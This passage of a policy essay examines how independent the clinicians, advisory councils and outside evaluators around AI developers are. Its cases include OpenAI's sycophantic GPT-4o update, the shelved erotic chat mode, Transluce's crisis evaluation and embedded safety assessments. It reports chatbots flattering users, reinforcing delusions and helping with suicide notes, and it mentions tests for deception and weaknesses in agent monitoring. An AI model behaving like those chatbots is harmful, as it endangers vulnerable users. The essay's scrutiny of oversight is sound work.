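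Employees at OpenAI have also noticed dangers early. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how the company's technology responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and others thought it risky to let Replika use the technology for its companion chatbots, while some colleagues believed that adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

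The argument is convincing about what insiders can see, but weaker as a case for leaving safety to them. Scolnick, Franklin and Krueger each saw a problem, but none could settle the matter alone. Franklin had the greatest effect, which he achieved by going to court.

### Where an AI developer's clinicians fit

A medical liaison discusses a finished drug, whereas a psychiatrist at an AI developer may help decide how the product behaves. Keeping her away from the product team would make her more independent but much less influential. Separation therefore has to apply to her pay and to who can overrule her, but she should still have access to the product team's data and early drafts.

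The table compares the drug companies' rules with what might serve the same purpose for a chatbot.

| Rule in drug companies | Possible equivalent for a chatbot | What OpenAI has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Liaisons report to medical affairs, not sales | Clinicians report to a safety team, not to the head of the product | One psychiatrist works in Safety Systems and another leads product policy, but not who sets their goals |
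| Liaisons have no sales targets | Clinicians' pay does not depend on growth in users | Nothing about clinicians' bonuses or shares |
| Medical staff check promotional material | A clinician approves the model's behaviour before release | Behaviour problems can block a launch, but not whether a clinician must agree |

The last row of the table stems from an update OpenAI released in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company tested several candidate versions of GPT-4o on some users, who liked one called HH best and were more likely to return to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH "felt off". It flattered users too much and did too much to keep them talking. OpenAI released HH anyway, then withdrew it within days because users complained.

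OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company weighed good test results against "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It went with the results, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". OpenAI says the testers had not explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem during their hands-on testing. Three employees told The New York Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection.

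These testers were experts in designing models, not clinicians. But a psychiatrist who thought a chatbot agreed too readily with a manic user would have had the same difficulty, because the company would have weighed her impression against a measured rise in user satisfaction. Drug companies require medical approval partly so that no one weighs a doctor's judgement against a sales forecast.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and users seem to like the model. This could be a real power, but the promise would be more credible if the company had said who could block a launch and what happens when that person and the head of the product disagree. The version that OpenAI brought back in place of HH was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman said had been too sycophantic. The company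 kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding.

OpenAI's researchers suggested reminding users to take a break, but the idea lapsed for months and seems never to have reached a formal decision. By April 2025 the product team was closely watching how many people came back each day or week. A reminder after three hours might not have lowered that number, since a user who stops at midnight can return the next morning.

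Pressure to grow continued after OpenAI began working with clinicians. In October 2025, the same month as the update the clinicians had helped with, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told all staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. There is no evidence that this pressure changed any clinician's advice, and a company is entitled to want more customers. But if a staff psychiatrist's bonus depended on that goal, it would be very like a sales target, which liaisons are not supposed to have.

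### When the specialist leaves

Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she built the "model policy" research team and led research on how the company's models should respond to users who show signs of distress or emotional over-reliance. In January 2026 she joined Anthropic, as Field (2026) reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*. Her new manager was Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

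Vallone wrote that the question she had worked on had "almost no established precedents" and that she was eager to continue her research. Her public comments do not support reading her move as a protest like Leike's. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI for the same few specialists, which may help explain the move.

The departure shows how much of this expertise can belong to individuals. A drug company that loses its medical director still has written procedures and a regulator that expects it to follow them. If an AI developer relies on one researcher's standing with colleagues to get safety changes made, her successor may have to start again. Competition for specialists also gives them some protection, because someone who can easily find another job risks less by arguing with her managers. A junior psychiatrist whose work visa depends on her employer has much less freedom to argue.

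### Budget, bonus and access

Readers can test how independent an AI developer's clinicians are by asking who sets their budget, who decides their bonus, and whether they can reach the chief executive without going through the head of product.

The budget determines how many conversations reviewers can read. In August 2025, OpenAI said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group searching through millions of ChatGPT messages and unable to keep up with the disturbing content.

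Reading every conversation would take a very large staff. In 2025, about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending five minutes on just one conversation from each of them would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time reviewers. Any company would therefore rely on software for most of the reviewing. But someone still has to decide how many conversations a trained person reads and which ones can wait, and those are clinical decisions even if a finance department makes them.

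A developer could base a clinician's bonus on the quality of her safety work and have someone outside the product team assess it. Shares are harder to separate from sales because their value depends on the whole company's growth. The developer could at least stop her from selling them until any harm from a launch has had time to appear.

Access to the chief executive matters most when an objection would cost the company money or embarrass it. Lawsuits filed in 2026 over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI staff recommended alerting the police about the alleged attacker, and that the company's global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked them. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*), and no court has ruled on it. If the allegation is true, the team that handles the company's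 public and political relations overruled people whose job was to assess danger, which separation is supposed to prevent.

Whether a concern reaches the chief executive can also depend on luck. In March 2025, Altman received several puzzling emails from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. He forwarded the emails to senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. A developer could make this more dependable by letting its clinicians take unresolved objections to the chief executive and requiring a written answer before launch. It could publish that rule, and who sets the clinicians' budgets and bonuses, without revealing anything about its users.

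## Advisory councils and the limits of advice

An outside adviser does not depend on the product team for her salary, but she usually sees a plan only when someone at the company shows it to her, and the company can ignore her advice. In January 2026, the members of OpenAI's wellbeing council objected to erotic chat in ChatGPT, but the company still intended to release it. OpenAI shelved the feature two months later, though it is hard to tell whether the council influenced that decision.

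### When advice makes a difference

Advice influences a decision only if the company would have decided differently without it. If a council asks for a crisis button that engineers finished the week before, the company can truthfully say that it followed the advice, though the advice changed nothing. A company can also reject advice and still be influenced by it, for example if it launches a feature the council opposed but adds a daily time limit in response.

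Companies' announcements about advisory councils tend to blur four different things. A company *consults* a council when it asks for a view before making up its mind. It *answers* the council when it says what it will do about the advice and why. It *follows* the advice when it does what the council recommended. A council can *stop* a decision only if the company has to wait even when it disagrees with the council. OpenAI has said that individual members' feedback shaped the tone of its alerts to parents, which is a claim to have consulted them and followed their advice. To judge how much influence they had, readers would also need to see the draft OpenAI had before it asked them.

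### Erotic chat in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced its eight-member council on 14 October 2025. Within hours, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults", now that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". He did not warn his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

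The subject was within the council's remit, since OpenAI had said in September that the members would advise on "product, research, and policy decisions". They had also met the company's teams in person the week before Altman's post. But Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* that the post surprised many executives, so Altman seems unlikely to have asked his outside advisers first.

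Critics of the plan included the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to film ratings, Fortune (2025) reported. He said the company would still respond appropriately to users in a mental-health crisis. The case for letting adults decide what they read is reasonable, but it depends on the software correctly identifying who is an adult and who is in crisis.

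OpenAI had planned to launch the feature in December. That month Fidji Simo, who ran the company's consumer products, said it would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, after OpenAI had improved its age prediction, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. The first delay came before the council's objection.

In January OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, and every member opposed it. They argued that erotic chat could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access to it. One member, thinking of users who had formed intense bonds with the chatbot and then died by suicide, said the feature could turn ChatGPT into a "sexy suicide coach". But OpenAI had made it clear to the members that it meant to go ahead. The Decoder describes a vote, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images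 or video* mentions only unanimous warnings, so it is unclear how formal the objection was.

Better age checks could address the worry about minors, but not the risk that adults become dependent on an erotic chatbot. At one point OpenAI's age-checking system was classifying about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that error rate would have let in about 12 million, and even a 2% rate would have let in two million. A stricter threshold would catch more teenagers but also lock out more adults. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

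Some employees shared the council's concerns, warning of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and users neglecting real relationships. *OpenAI Shelves Adult Mode Chatbot Amid Ethical Concerns, Strategic Turn* reports that one former senior employee gave the project as a main reason for leaving. In January, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had criticised the plan. Dataconomy reports that the dismissal came after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The order of events does not show that her criticism contributed to her dismissal.

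At the start of March OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as gains in intelligence and a better personality. The explanation, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, did not mention the council. Later that month the Journal revealed the council's opposition and reported that OpenAI still hoped to launch in a month or so.

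Before the end of March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the feature on hold indefinitely. The company said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarizes the newspaper's findings most fully. Engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual content and struggled to reverse that safely. When they used data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

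OpenAI has not launched the feature since. In September 2026 the feature still had no release date and the existing restrictions on erotic content still applied, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

### Did the council change the outcome?

The simplest explanation is that the advice failed. OpenAI heard a unanimous objection from experts it had picked and continued with its plans for two more months. The reported reasons for shelving the chatbot include investors' doubts, unreliable age checks and models that produced illegal scenarios, all of which would have existed without a council. OpenAI also closed its Sora video app in the same week, as executives tried to shed what AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) calls peripheral projects, so it might have dropped the chatbot whatever its advisers thought.

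But the advice may have worked slowly, staying in people's minds until events made it harder to dismiss. When OpenAI finally gave a reason for waiting, it cited emotional attachment, the council's main worry about adults. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the idea of reminding users to take a break had likewise lapsed until reports of harm revived it. However, OpenAI's own staff were also raising the concern about attachment, so the company could have got it from them.

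It is also possible that the leak persuaded OpenAI to drop its plan when private advice had not. In January the objection was private and OpenAI could easily disregard it. In March anyone could read that the company's own experts feared a "sexy suicide coach", at a time when bereaved families were suing it. The memorable phrase gave investors who worried about OpenAI's reputation more reason for concern, and the company gave up its plan within weeks. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI had already discussed scrapping the project altogether. If those discussions began before the Journal's article, the leak may only have hastened the decision.

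Choosing between these explanations would require knowing when OpenAI decided to stop, who argued for stopping, and whether the investors and staff who objected knew what the council had said. None of that is public. The plan's collapse is only weak evidence that the council was influential. Suppose the plan had a 70% chance of collapsing because of investors, staff and bad age checks alone, and an 85% chance if the council was also influential. A reader who first thought the council equally likely to be influential or not should, after the collapse, put the chance that it was influential at only about 55% (0.85 divided by the sum of 0.85 and 0.70).

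The counterfactual test is also flawed when several objections are each strong enough to stop a plan. If the council had given no advice, the investors' objections or the problems with age checks would still have stopped it. The test would then give none of these objections any influence, although together they stopped the plan. It is better in such cases to ask whether the advice sped up the decision or changed its details. OpenAI had planned to allow only text at launch, with no erotic images, voice or video, and to encourage users to seek relationships in the real world. Either measure could have come from the council, or from staff before the council met. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the January advice and its reply, which it could do without disclosing any user's data.

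### Axon, Google and Meta

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The members could not block a product, but they published reports under their own names. In 2019 they advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon announced that it would not sell the feature for the time being. The company also doubted whether the technology was accurate enough, so it might have made the same decision without the board.

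In spring 2022, Axon's advisory board voted 8 to 4 against a limited trial of Taser-armed drones for police. A few weeks later, a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days after the shooting, Axon announced that it was developing such drones to protect schools, a much broader plan than the one its board had rejected. Members had pleaded with the company before the announcement to pull back. Within days, nine of the 12 resigned, saying publicly that the company had seemed to many of them to be trading on the tragedy. Chief executive Rick Smith paused the project that same weekend. He said he had wanted to start a conversation and regretted that members had left before he could address their questions.

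The board had leverage because its members had good reputations and were free to explain publicly why they were resigning. They were more open than OpenAI's council, whose objection became public when a newspaper reported it two months later. But many other people had also condemned the idea of armed drones in schools, and Smith might have paused the project without the resignations. The nine who left could also use the threat of resignation only once. They could still criticise Axon's next plan from outside, but they had lost the chance to see it early.

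Google dissolved its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council nine days after announcing its eight members in March 2019, before it could give any advice. Google had planned four council meetings for that year. Thousands of employees had signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had withdrawn, saying the council was not the right forum for him.

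The employees had far more leverage than the council's members. Google needed the employees to keep working, but it could close the council without affecting its products. Whether or not the employees were right about James, the other members had little protection. They had no fixed terms, no budget of their own and no published work that Google would have had to respond to.

Meta gave its Oversight Board much more protection. The board reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. To fund the board, Meta paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. Members serve three-year terms, and Meta cannot dismiss them for a decision it dislikes. The board publishes its rulings, and Meta must carry out those on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board may also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta can refuse,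 but must reply publicly within 60 days.

In its best-known case, the board ruled in May 2021 that Facebook had been justified in suspending Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but that an indefinite suspension had no basis in the company's rules. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose two years. The board clearly influenced the outcome, because Facebook had asked it to approve the suspension as it stood. But Facebook refused to answer some of the board's questions, including whether its design had amplified Trump's posts. Months later, leaked documents showed that a programme called cross-check, which gave politicians and celebrities gentler treatment, was much larger than the board had understood, and the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

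The board's decisions bind Meta only on individual posts and closely similar ones. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. These changes affected far more people than any ruling on a single post, and the board could only criticise them afterwards. In April it called the announcement hasty and a departure from Meta's regular procedure. Meta cannot take back the money it has paid into the board's trust, but the board will eventually need more and has no other large funder.

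An AI developer could not simply copy this arrangement, because a chatbot writes a new answer each time and most conversations are private. A panel could instead rule on disputed examples, deciding for instance whether ChatGPT should end a reply to a withdrawn user with a question that keeps her talking. If the developer had to add each ruling to its taxonomy, a few dozen cases could affect millions of conversations. The panel would still need a say in which examples it saw, because otherwise the developer could send it only minor disputes.

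### Whether an expert should join

A psychiatrist whom a developer invites onto a council may suspect that the company mainly wants her name. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger called this sort of thing "ethics washing" in 2019, after serving on a European Commission expert group on AI that included many people from industry. His complaint was that the group had dropped its "red lines", uses of AI that it would have ruled out entirely. Applied to a company's council, the argument runs roughly as follows:

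1. A council of respected experts makes the public, lawmakers and perhaps a jury think better of the company.
2. The company gets most of this benefit on the day it announces the council, before anyone has given any advice.
3. Members who cannot stop a decision or speak about it afterwards have no way to make the benefit depend on the company's conduct.
4. Joining on those terms therefore lends the company a good name without changing what it does.

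OpenAI's council fits the argument's second step well, since the company announced it just as criticism of ChatGPT was growing. But the third step holds only for members who stay silent. Axon's board withdrew the credibility it had lent the company. A member who is free to resign and say why has some leverage from her first day, because the company knows that her departure would hurt it more than never having invited her. A clinician should therefore read the confidentiality agreement before she looks at the list of other members.

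The usual reply is that if good people refuse to serve, the company will appoint people who know less or object less. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist whom Google had appointed to its advisory council, defended outside advice in a blog post called *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*. Under this reply, the counterfactual test applies to the clinician herself, whose contribution is whatever she adds beyond what her replacement would have added. The suicide-prevention experts who urged OpenAI to consult their field evidently thought such advice was worth giving. A specialist who knows how to ask about suicidal thoughts could prevent a dangerous mistake in a single meeting, even if she never wins an argument about the company's strategy.

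Still, this reply would justify joining almost any council on any terms, because someone worse might always accept. It also depends on the company being able to replace her easily. If one psychiatrist refuses, OpenAI can ask another, but if most leading suicide researchers refuse until the company lets them publish their advice, it will have to accept their terms or announce a council without the experts people expect to see on it. Experts therefore have more bargaining power as a group than individually, and much more before they accept than afterwards. A professional association could help by publishing minimum terms for its members, though this might be awkward for the American Psychological Association, which now works with OpenAI.

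The strength of the arguments for and against joining a council depends on what the council discusses. An expert who advises a developer on how to word an alert to a frightened parent can do a lot of good while lending the company little undeserved credit. But she is probably helping the company more than its users if it wants a panel of professors to cite while it launches a product they have opposed.

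### Terms that give advice more weight

Advisers need to hear about a plan while the company can still change it quietly. OpenAI's council discussed erotic chat three months after Altman, the chief executive, had promised it publicly, when backing down would have embarrassed him. Axon's board learned of the plan for schools too late to do more than plead. A developer could promise to bring certain changes to its council before announcing them, such as weaker protections for teenagers or features that encourage emotional or sexual attachment. Early notice increases the risk of leaks, which is a fair reason to require confidentiality until the announcement but a poor one to require it indefinitely.

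The council should also give its advice in writing. News reports disagree on whether OpenAI's council voted, and a short dated document would have settled that. It would also let outsiders compare the plan before and after the advice, which is usually the closest available test of the council's influence. Company lawyers may prefer a conversation, because a written warning can be used as evidence in court if the company ignores it. That legal risk gives the company a reason to take the warning seriously, but it may also tempt the company to ask its advisers fewer difficult questions. Such questions would be harder to avoid if the council met regularly and its members could add to the agenda.

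If a company has to reply to its advisers in writing, someone there has to find a reason for its decision. Advisers can't dispute a bare "We plan to go ahead", but if the company adds "because our age checks now miss fewer than 1% of minors", they can ask to see that claim tested. Meta's 60-day deadline would be too slow for a developer that releases models every few weeks, so the developer would have to reply before the launch. It could still reject the advice, but its reasons would be on record.

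Freedom to speak publicly makes the other terms harder to ignore. Council members could reasonably keep quiet about unreleased features and private conversations, but be free to publish their advice once a product is on sale or the company has cited their involvement in its defence. Publishing the advice would also help credibility, because other clinicians could judge its quality. Some members might soften their views if they knew everyone would read them, but the council could publish its collective advice without recording who said what.

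Fixed terms protect members who use that freedom. If a company can drop a critic at any time without explanation, the other members will notice and may hold back their own criticism. Published terms would also show whether the two members who disappeared from OpenAI's page had finished their terms or left early. If only the company can renew a three-year term, a member still has a reason to be agreeable in her third year. A longer, non-renewable term would avoid that problem. So would letting the council choose its own new members, although it may end up with people who all think alike.

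## Independence of outside evaluators and researchers

A clinician who doesn't want a seat on a developer's council can test its chatbot from outside. People tend to call such work independent if the developer did not pay for it, but money is only one way to depend on a company. A professor with a public grant may still need the developer's permission to see a single real conversation. A colleague living on the developer's grant may have a contract that lets her publish whatever she finds. To judge how independent a project is, a reader can ask five questions:

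- Who pays for the work, and can they stop paying?
- Who decides what to study?
- Who controls the models, data and staff that the evaluator needs to see?
- Who can delay, cut or block the report?
- Whom do the evaluators hope to work for next?

### Transluce's test of 77 model variants

On 31 August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce published what it calls the most expansive independent evaluation so far of how chatbots respond to people in a mental-health crisis. It tested 77 model variants that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. The developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

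Transluce wrote profiles of 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult cases, and had software play them in conversation with each model. This produced more than 50,000 conversations and over a million messages, or about 20 per conversation. If every simulated user talked to every variant, each pair had about four conversations. Repetition matters because a chatbot can answer the same person well one time and badly the next. But these conversations were much shorter than the months-long ones described in the lawsuits, so the test may miss harm that builds up slowly.

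Automated judges then scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations including the American Psychological Association (APA), Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Crisis Text Line. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven, which Transluce identified during the work, are less clear-cut.

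The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and directed people to human support more often. As with OpenAI's own hard tests, these rates don't apply to ordinary users. The gap between the best and worst of the new models is more informative because they all faced the same simulated people.

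The comparison with older models is limited because developers had already removed those models from their consumer apps. Transluce could test them only through the API, without any extra safeguards the apps may have had. For models it could test both ways, Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. This makes it less likely, but doesn't rule out, that the old apps were much safer than the API results suggest.

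Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated a user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with a story about suicide when the details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and a few helped with farewell notes to loved ones. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios' *Study* (2026) that models "aren't great at detecting that". Transluce noticed the creative-writing problem, among others, during the evaluation. It could add new kinds of failure to the list, which a contracted reviewer cannot do if she sees only the answers a developer sends her.

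### Published contracts and the AEF-1 standard

Transluce needed developers' help to make the test realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental-health support. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to compare their apps with their APIs. Transluce also tested models from five other developers, with which it announced no such arrangement. Developers can make this kind of evaluation less accurate by refusing to cooperate, but they can't prevent it.

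A company that grants access can attach conditions to it, so Transluce published a template of the agreements it signed with the three developers. Readers can check the template for a clause that would let a developer veto a finding, but they still have to trust that no company negotiated different terms. OpenAI has published much less about its terms with its wellbeing council or the APA.

Transluce also published a detailed disclosure under AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write the standard, explains how it applies AEF-1 in its own work:

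- It seeks enough access to do the job, and says publicly where the access was insufficient.
- It discloses funding and other conflicts of interest, and never accepts payment that depends on the results.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its reports.
- It describes the tests, the model settings and the results in enough detail for readers to interpret them.
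- It lets developers identify confidential information before publication, but not remove findings because they are unfavourable, and it says whether any cuts affect the conclusions.

An evaluator can follow these rules and still take a developer's money to cover its costs, as SecureBio sometimes does. AEF-1 therefore relies partly on disclosure, which readers don't use very well. It also relies on evaluators to hold themselves to rules they wrote. Schwettmann and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, were speakers at the event where the AI Evaluator Forum planned to release its new standard.

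In 2025 OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, to remove one reference from a review of the company's methods. METR (2025) had mentioned differences between a draft of an OpenAI paper and the published version, and OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR agreed, and says its conclusions did not change. But it had mentioned the differences while discussing how OpenAI responded to one of its recommendations, so even this small cut deprived readers of a clue about whether the advice had changed anything.

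The APA's role in Transluce's expert group creates a less obvious dependence. OpenAI announced its own work with the APA in the same month that the evaluation came out. One organisation in a group of more than 30 experts could hardly have skewed the 14 definitions by itself, and there is no sign that it tried. However, if the APA's next advisory and Transluce's next evaluation agree about ChatGPT, the two opinions would not be entirely independent.

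### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Transluce's relationship with OpenAI became closer that autumn. In November 2026, Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that some of its staff would work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They were to study OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, not its handling of suicide or psychosis.

Money poses little threat to Transluce's independence in the pilot, but OpenAI has considerable control over access and some over publication. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and under the agreement Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses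 only internally. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and will disclose which requests OpenAI declined. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted version.

OpenAI made similar arrangements with METR, Goodfire and Apollo Research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of its agreement. In September, Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not met the promise, but welcomes its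 voluntary decision to let credible evaluators in.

OpenAI has also tried to shape what assessors look at. In September it published four areas it wanted them to test and seven principles for their work, including time for developers to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes good sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less for a chatbot that encourages delusions, because users and their families could protect themselves if they knew. If a developer gets time to make repairs, the evaluator should report how the chatbot behaved before and after them, or readers will learn only about the safer version.

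The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures, "cool off periods" and publication. OpenAI has published nothing similar for its wellbeing council or its physician network. A cooling-off period makes an evaluator wait before taking a job with a company she has assessed. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that without one, she may soften her findings in the hope of being hired. Nuclear inspectors, bank supervisors and auditors already face cooling-off rules.

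A one-year cooling-off period would have delayed Sara Johansen's move from OpenAI's council to its staff, and that move may have been good for users. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that these rules limit people's careers and make recruitment harder. They also suggest rotating evaluators between assessments so that nobody gets too comfortable with the staff, but each new evaluator then has to learn the company's systems. Because a council member advises rather than certifies, it might be enough to publish the date she began discussing a job and have her stop speaking publicly about the company's safety from then on.

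Nobody has announced an embedded assessment of how a chatbot treats people in distress, though the method would suit the subject well. In 2026, METR placed one person inside Anthropic for three weeks, and that person found weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its AI agents that METR called "highly non-obvious" without inside knowledge. A psychiatrist embedded at OpenAI could look for conversations in which the software missed a user at risk, without those conversations leaving the company. She would need a good deal of help from OpenAI. If the software missed one such conversation in every 10,000, she would have to read about 10,000 random conversations to find one, so she would want to start with those that had nearly triggered a warning.

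### Anthropic's grants

In 2026 Anthropic announced a $5 million programme to fund research into how AI affects users' wellbeing. It also offers researchers technical support and access to its models, and promises that they will "work fully independently". They are to publish their work openly so that any developer can use it. Applications closed on 21 September, and Anthropic said it would tell applicants by 5 October whether it wanted a full proposal.

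The promise applies only after a researcher has won a grant. Before that, Anthropic chooses the subject and the winners, and it describes a good proposal in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*. The advice is mostly sound. Anthropic asks researchers to involve clinicians, check automated graders against human experts and avoid using a model to grade itself or related models. It also suggests at least 100 different test cases for long conversations and 1,000 for single answers. A test that met all of this would be better than many existing ones.

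One of Anthropic's criteria is harder to treat as purely technical. It wants every test to measure *overrefusal*, where the chatbot refuses or hedges when it should have helped, as well as harmful answers. Refusing to talk to a frightened person can hurt them, but clinicians disagree about when a chatbot should hand someone over to a human, and a developer has a commercial interest in the answer. A psychologist who thinks chatbots should immediately hand over every suicidal user would have to defend that view to a funder whose own product does otherwise, or choose another topic.

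The programme also pays for tests of what models say, though Anthropic introduces it as research into how AI affects people. A team that wanted to follow 1,000 heavy users for a year would have to find the money elsewhere. This could produce more evidence about chatbots' answers than about their users' lives, a mild version of the imbalance that tobacco companies' research bodies created. However, spending $5 million on one neglected kind of research is no reason to suspect Anthropic of the same intention. Anthropic could reduce the imbalance by letting outsiders choose the projects, or by paying for some long studies too.

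### Car makers and the Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, an American research organisation, has studied the effects of air pollution on health since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the research, and a second, which had no part in choosing it, reviews the results. Both committees work independently of the sponsors (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

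The institute's most famous test concerned a 1990s Harvard study of six American cities, which linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The EPA drew on the study for stricter limits on pollution, and industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard's researchers refused because they had promised the participants confidentiality, but they agreed to let the institute appoint a separate team to reanalyse the data. In 2000 that team largely confirmed the original findings.

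Both sides had reason to take the result seriously, because car makers stood to gain from a weaker link and the EPA from a stronger one. Two AI developers could not provide that protection of opposing interests on questions where they want the same answer. A government and several developers together could come closer to the original model.

OpenAI's estimates of dangerous answers in real conversations pose the same difficulty as Harvard's data. An institute trusted by both the company and its critics could appoint clinicians to examine a sample in private and publish the totals. But because a chatbot company creates new records every second, unlike the fixed set Harvard's researchers had, the institute would also need to verify how the company chose the sample.

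### Meta's 2020 election studies

Outside researchers have already worked with a technology company under terms that were mostly public. Before the 2020 American election, Meta agreed to work with 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people's politics. It paid for the data collection but did not pay the academics. They registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers, and Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023.

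Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's appointed observer. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project was not a model for others. In *Science*, he called the result "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew how the company's systems worked, so the academics could ask only about things they knew existed, and Meta had little reason to tell them about the rest.

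In one experiment, the researchers replaced some users' ordinary algorithmic Facebook feed with posts in chronological order. This made no significant difference to how politically polarised the users were. In 2024 another team pointed out in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so the experiment had compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the ordinary one. The results may have been accurate for those months, but they were a poor guide to how Facebook normally worked.

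The same thing could easily happen with a chatbot. Suppose a university studied ChatGPT's effect on lonely people while OpenAI was testing a new safeguard on some of them. Even if the university designed the study well and had full control over the paper, its conclusion could be about a version of ChatGPT that most people never used. The study's contract should require the company to report every change to the model or its safeguards during the study.

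### Five scores for each project

The table scores the projects on the five questions. "Strong" means the developer or industry has little control over that part of the work, and "weak" means it has a lot. The scores are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move several of them up or down.

| Project | Money | Choice of question | Access | Publication | Future career |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
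| Transluce's August evaluation | Probably strong: a nonprofit ran it | Strong: Transluce and clinicians chose the behaviours | Partial: three developers granted extra access | Strong: data, criteria and a contract template are public | Partial: Transluce wants more work inside developers |
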